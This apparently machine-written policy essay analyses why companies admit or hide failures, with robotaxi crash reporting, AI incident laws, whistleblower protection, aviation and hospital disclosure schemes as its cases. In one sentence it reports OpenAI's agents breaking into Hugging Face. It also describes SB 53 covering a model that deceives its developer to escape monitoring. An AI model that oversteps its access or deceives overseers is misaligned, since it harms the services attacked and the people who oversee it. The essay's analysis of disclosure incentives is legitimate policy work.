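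A dispute over three firings at OpenAI concerns q, the chance of discovery. In October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings were unrelated to raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this, and one reported being told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR. The researchers fear that what the company has said about the firings has discouraged open disagreement about safety.

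Outsiders cannot settle that dispute from the two sides' statements. A company can have good reasons to control sensitive information, but even a legitimate dismissal could make other employees more cautious. If each of 100 employees who knew about a failure had a 0.5% chance of revealing it instead of 1%, the chance that at least one of them would reveal it would fall from 63% to 39%. Giving employees an approved way to speak to outside evaluators would help prevent that drop without letting them publish whatever they like.

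Withholding dangerous detail is different from hiding a failure. If a model's safeguards fail and it explains how to make a weapon, the developer can report the failure without publishing the instructions. The two are harder to tell apart when the sensitive information is also the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had until October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

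The redactions left METR's conclusion visible, and fast progress is not in itself a failure. METR had also seen the evidence, so at least one outside organisation could judge whether the published estimate was fair, but readers have to take much of that judgement on trust. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is safety, yet a company would also want to keep such information from competitors, and the redactions would look the same in either case. METR separately criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration. That complaint is more directly about disclosure, though Anthropic could have understated the acceleration without intending to hide it.

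### Choosing not to look

A developer can avoid the choice between admitting and hiding a failure by never finding out about it. Suppose again that D is 100 and H is 300, and that the chance of discovery is 40%. Hiding costs 120 on average, so the developer would do better to admit the failure. But if the public is more forgiving of ignorance than of a cover-up, a failure the developer never knew about might cost only 200 when it came out. The expected cost of ignorance is 0.4 × 200, or 80, which is less than the 100 for admitting the failure, and the developer also saves the cost of testing.

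Heavier punishment for cover-ups could therefore lead some developers to avoid looking for faults they would otherwise have found and hidden. Pedestrians and users would be no safer, and possibly less safe, since a developer that hides a fault can at least repair it quietly. The calculation also leaves out a benefit of testing, which is that a developer that finds a fault early may be able to fix it before anyone gets hurt. That benefit is largest for faults that would cause frequent or serious accidents, and smallest for rare faults that are expensive to find.

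People do not seem very forgiving of ignorance. In Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking scenarios, participants considered a developer who had skipped safety tests about as responsible as one who had ignored a known danger. Marchant and Bazzi cite an analysis in which the three most common reasons for punitive damages were failing to gather enough safety information, leaving a known danger in place, and knowingly misleading the public. If ignorance is punished nearly as severely as a cover-up, a developer gains little by not looking for dangers.

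A company can also fail to check the evidence without planning to. A contractor at the scene of the Cruise crash photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved, and the pictures were in a company database by 2:23 a.m. Quinn Emanuel found no sign that this information reached the leadership promptly. For more than a week, nobody interviewed the remote operators who had been monitoring the car, and the chief legal officer went into briefings with officials without knowing about the dragging. A duty to check the evidence before each briefing might have helped an executive who did not know the truth, but a rule against lying would not have.

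## Reporting rules and their effect on disclosure

If admitting a failure costs a developer D and being caught hiding it costs H, a developer that cares only about money will hide the failure when q, the chance of discovery, is below D/H. Governments can change all three numbers. A duty to report incidents raises H, because leaving something out becomes an offence, and it can raise q if a regulator checks the reports against other records. Independent investigators and protected whistleblowers also raise q. Confidential reporting schemes and lower penalties for companies that report themselves reduce D. The rules for autonomous systems rely mostly on duties and penalties, whereas aviation and some hospitals have also tried to reduce D.

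### A discount for honesty

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out how lenient the authorities should be with people who report themselves. Someone who stays silent faces an expected penalty of q × H, the chance of being caught times the penalty if caught. Setting the penalty for reporting, D, slightly below that is enough to make reporting worthwhile. Suppose H is 300 and q is 25%. The expected penalty for silence is then 75, so a developer facing a D of 100 stays silent but will report if the government lowers D to 74.

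This hardly weakens the incentive to prevent failures, because a failure now costs the developer 74 instead of an expected 75. The government also saves the expense of finding out who was responsible.

The discount has to be very large when discovery is unlikely. If q is 5%, a developer will report only if doing so costs less than 15, a twentieth of the full penalty. People who feel betrayed by the failure may see such a large discount as letting the company off. The government also controls only part of D. If lawsuits and lost customers account for 80 of the original 100, waiving every fine still leaves D above 75, and the developer stays silent. Betrayal aversion mainly raises these private costs, so official leniency may have the least effect when the public is angriest.

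### Crash reports in the United States

Companies that make or run automated vehicles have had to report crashes to NHTSA since 2021. The current version of the rule, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It applies if an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

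The company has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. If the car was driving itself, the five-day deadline also applies when any vehicle needed towing. The company reports less serious crashes of self-driving cars monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

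The five days begin when the company hears of an alleged crash from any source, including a news story, even if it hasn't verified the facts. A company therefore can't delay its report by not investigating.

The 2025 version reduced the paperwork by removing a one-day deadline for some crashes, adding the damage threshold, and ending routine updates and monthly reports from companies with no crashes. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates that about 110 companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319. That is about 175 hours per company, so the paperwork gives companies little reason to hide a crash.

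Companies no longer have to report most minor collisions in which another driver hits a stationary robotaxi, so some useful information is lost. These collisions are common. Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, analysed 970 Californian crash reports and found that the largest group, 266, were rear-end crashes involving a stopped autonomous vehicle. NHTSA says that minor collisions seldom give it anything to act on, but a series of them could show that a company's cars stop where human drivers don't expect them to.

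Corrections can also take longer. A company that learns something new about a serious crash on 4 October has until 15 November to file an update, although NHTSA asks companies to correct known errors as soon as possible. Cruise's omission of the dragging from its first report would also break the current rule, because the company knew about it when it filed.

Fines for breaking the rule are modest. The maximum is $27,874 per violation per day, so a single omission that lasted 31 days could cost about $864,000. One violation would take nearly 14 years to reach the overall cap of $139 million. For a large company, the fines probably matter less than giving NHTSA a reason to investigate or facing criminal charges for a false report.

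NHTSA declined to require near-miss reports, mileage figures or outside verification. It argues that verification would delay the first report, and that it already compares reports with police records, news stories and complaints. Without mileage figures, outsiders can't calculate a company's crash rate from these data alone.

The public sees the reports in a monthly data release, but companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in live freeway lanes in Florida and Arizona in October 2025 with driver assistance engaged. Other vehicles hit them, and both drivers died. Tesla withheld all three items in both reports. NHTSA has the full reports, but readers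 of the public data can't find out why the cars stopped. The Dutch regulator that approved Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance software also sealed its safety review at the company's request.

### California's vehicle rules

California adopted stricter rules in April 2026. Companies with deployed vehicles must give the California DMV the full federal crash report by the federal deadline, and must keep doing so even if NHTSA cancels its own rule. They must also save at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before each collision and keep it for three years. Saving the data raises q because the evidence survives, and victims should not have to recover it themselves, as the plaintiffs did in the Miami case against Tesla.

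Quarterly reports cover miles driven, system failures, and cases of driverless cars getting stuck. For test vehicles, the system-failure reports replace an older count of "disengagements", which included every time a test driver switched off the automation, even as a precaution. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the old count gave little insight into safety. The old count may also have discouraged caution, since a company could improve its figures by telling drivers to intervene less. The new count includes only takeovers prompted by a malfunction, which gives the company more say over what to report.

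Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. After a traffic stop, the officer may leave the notice in the car, so the DMV may depend on the company to pass it on. But a company that withheld the notice would be hiding a violation that a police officer had seen.

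The DMV can suspend a permit over misleading information, and can do so immediately if the company misrepresented the safety of its system. That is a much bigger threat than NHTSA's daily fines. The new rules also allow smaller measures, such as limits on where, when and how many cars may drive, so a company could lose less by being honest. For example, a company that admits its cars drive badly in fog might only have to stop driving them in fog, rather than lose its whole business.

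According to Consumer Watchdog, the California DMV at first refused to release any crash reports, citing confidentiality, but relented after the Associated Press objected. Its first release covered nine crashes. The current deployment rules give the DMV the complete federal reports but do not settle how much of the withheld material the public may see.

### Incident reports for AI systems

The main laws on AI incidents differ in what they count as an incident and how quickly developers must report it.

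| Law | What developers must report | To whom | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | National regulators | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | No routine publication |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible fixes | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay" | No routine publication |
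| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or injury is imminent | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents at large developers | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yearly report by that office |

The EU's reporting duty for general-purpose AI models has applied since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice sets firmer deadlines for its signatories, including five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for these systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reporting duty would then apply to little before those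 dates. The AI Act mostly leaves cars to separate vehicle law.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Under SB 53, losing control of a model or having its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) stolen counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so only the deception category might have covered the attack. A developer could therefore obey the law without disclosing failures that many people would want to know about.

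The public sees little of what developers report. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. The yearly summaries that Fisher Phillips describes will be anonymous, but readers may still be able to identify the developers because the industry has so few large ones.

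SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, so the state does not depend entirely on developers. Large developers must send the state confidential summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. Outsiders would otherwise have almost no chance of discovering these risks.

### Whistleblowers and investigators

Employees are often the only people who can tell what a company has left out of its report. California's SB 53 forbids AI developers to punish certain employees for warning the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or colleagues with the power to act. The protection covers warnings about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these warnings.

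This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents. Suppose 100 people know about a failure, 20 of them are protected, and protection raises each person's chance of revealing it from 0.5% to 1%. The chance that at least one person speaks is then

1 − 0.99²⁰ × 0.995⁸⁰ ≈ 45%

It would be 39% if nobody were protected and 63% if everyone were. The list of approved recipients also omits outside evaluators such as METR, so this law would not clearly protect an employee fired for talking to one.

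American vehicle law goes further and offers rewards. An employee whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. NHTSA paid more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer in 2021. Rewards should raise q more than protection alone, because an employee who reports a serious fault may never work in the industry again. They could also tempt someone to let a small problem grow until it is big enough to earn a reward, although an employee who waits risks losing the reward to a colleague.

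Independent investigators raise q by looking for evidence that nobody has volunteered. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and some road crashes, including the fatal Uber crash of 2018. It can't fine anyone, and courts may not use its conclusions in lawsuits for damages, so a company risks somewhat less by cooperating. AI laboratories have no equivalent investigator. METR has investigated some of their failures, but only with access that the laboratories chose to give.

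### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached other airlines.

The FAA invited pilots to report their mistakes, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who has broken a rule and files a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA finds out about the violation some other way. This protection excludes deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, and pilots with another violation in the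 previous five years.

The scheme has received more than two million reports, so it persuades people to come forward. It is much harder to tell how many accidents it has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. The reports are also a poor measure of how often mistakes happen, because pilots have the strongest reason to file when they think a controller has noticed their mistake. Pilots whose mistakes nobody saw gain little from filing except the satisfaction of helping others.

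The aviation reporting scheme may not transfer easily to robotaxis or AI laboratories. Removing a pilot's name from a report usually hides who made a mistake because there are tens of thousands of flights a day. Readers could narrow a report about a robotaxi stuck on a railway crossing in Phoenix to one or two companies. Pilots also have a personal reason to report hazards that could kill them. Executives deciding whether to report a software fault have less of this incentive because they are seldom in the car.

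### Hospitals that admit mistakes

In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors, apologising, and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Many lawyers would have expected this to be expensive. Studdert and colleagues forecast in *Disclosure of Medical Injury to Patients* (2007) that disclosure would probably increase the number of claims, because most injured patients never sue and many don't know that an error harmed them. A hospital is therefore unlikely to be held to account for an error it doesn't disclose, so admitting one seems to be against its interests.

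Kachalia and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, found that after Michigan introduced its program, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 to 0.95 years, and average monthly liability costs fell by about 59%.

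Some of the improvement may have had other causes, because malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan towards the end of the study. Kachalia and colleagues (2018) later compared Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme with hospitals that did not. Some adopters had better trends in new claims and legal costs, most other outcomes did not change significantly, and no hospital did worse. These results make it doubtful that honesty reliably saves a hospital money, but neither state saw the feared flood of claims.

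These results suggest that the way a hospital admits an error can lower D, perhaps because many patients sue partly to find out what happened. A robotaxi company could make the same offer to an injured pedestrian, though the pedestrian has no earlier relationship with the company to repair. Victims may also accept too little if an offer comes before they know how badly they are hurt. Paying for an independent lawyer to advise them would reduce that risk and make the offer look less like an attempt to buy silence.

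### When people learn of secret reports

Confidentiality encourages companies to report faults, but it can also create a second betrayal. A family whose daughter dies in a robotaxi may learn that the company had reported the fault months earlier and that the regulator had kept the report secret. Although the company was honest with the regulator, the family may feel that both deceived the public.

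This possibility affects the company's choice too. Suppose again that H is 300, that q is 30%, and that a public admission costs 100. Silence costs 90 on average, so the company prefers it to going public. A confidential report costs only 20 if it stays secret, plus another 200 if the public learns of it and resents the secrecy. With r as the chance of that happening, the company reports if

20 + 200r < 90

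The company therefore reports only if r is below 35%. Breaking a promise of confidentiality could be worse than never making one, because companies that expect leaks will stop reporting.

No experiment described here compares reactions to a secret report with reactions to a hidden failure. The closest evidence is the American vaccine study, in which people reacted most strongly to risks that came from scientists or the government. If people react similarly to a regulator's secret files, the reaction could harm every company the regulator has approved, including those with nothing to hide.

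One way to reduce the conflict is to keep near misses confidential but make accidents public, roughly as aviation does. Then people who have been hurt don't have to learn the facts from a leak. But whether a fault injures someone can be a matter of luck, and most failures inside AI laboratories have not injured anyone, so applying the same rule there would keep nearly all the early warnings secret.

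Regulators could also publish the facts of a robotaxi incident, such as the car's movements, its software version and the conditions, while protecting engineers' candid opinions about the cause. The National Transportation Safety Board makes a similar distinction in aviation, where it may not release cockpit recordings but publishes transcripts of the relevant parts. NHTSA's rule currently lets companies request secrecy for much of the factual information. Companies would object that publishing it helps competitors, which is more plausible for the design of the software than for the fact that a car stopped in a freeway lane.

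Software security offers a third model. Researchers who find a flaw commonly give the company about 90 days to fix it before they publish. A regulator could keep a report sealed for a similar period and then release it automatically. The company would still face public anger, but it could announce the repair at the same time. Critics could fairly object that passengers would spend three months riding in cars with a known fault. If the danger were serious, the report would have to come out early or the cars would have to come off the road. Dangerous technical details should stay secret even after the deadline.

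A regulator can also announce in advance which reports are confidential, publish how many it receives and how long repairs take, and let an independent inspector check a sample. People who know the rule have less reason to feel deceived by it, but few will read it, and it would be little comfort to the family in the example. They would want to know why nobody had warned them. The regulator could have issued a public warning about the fault without naming the company that reported it.
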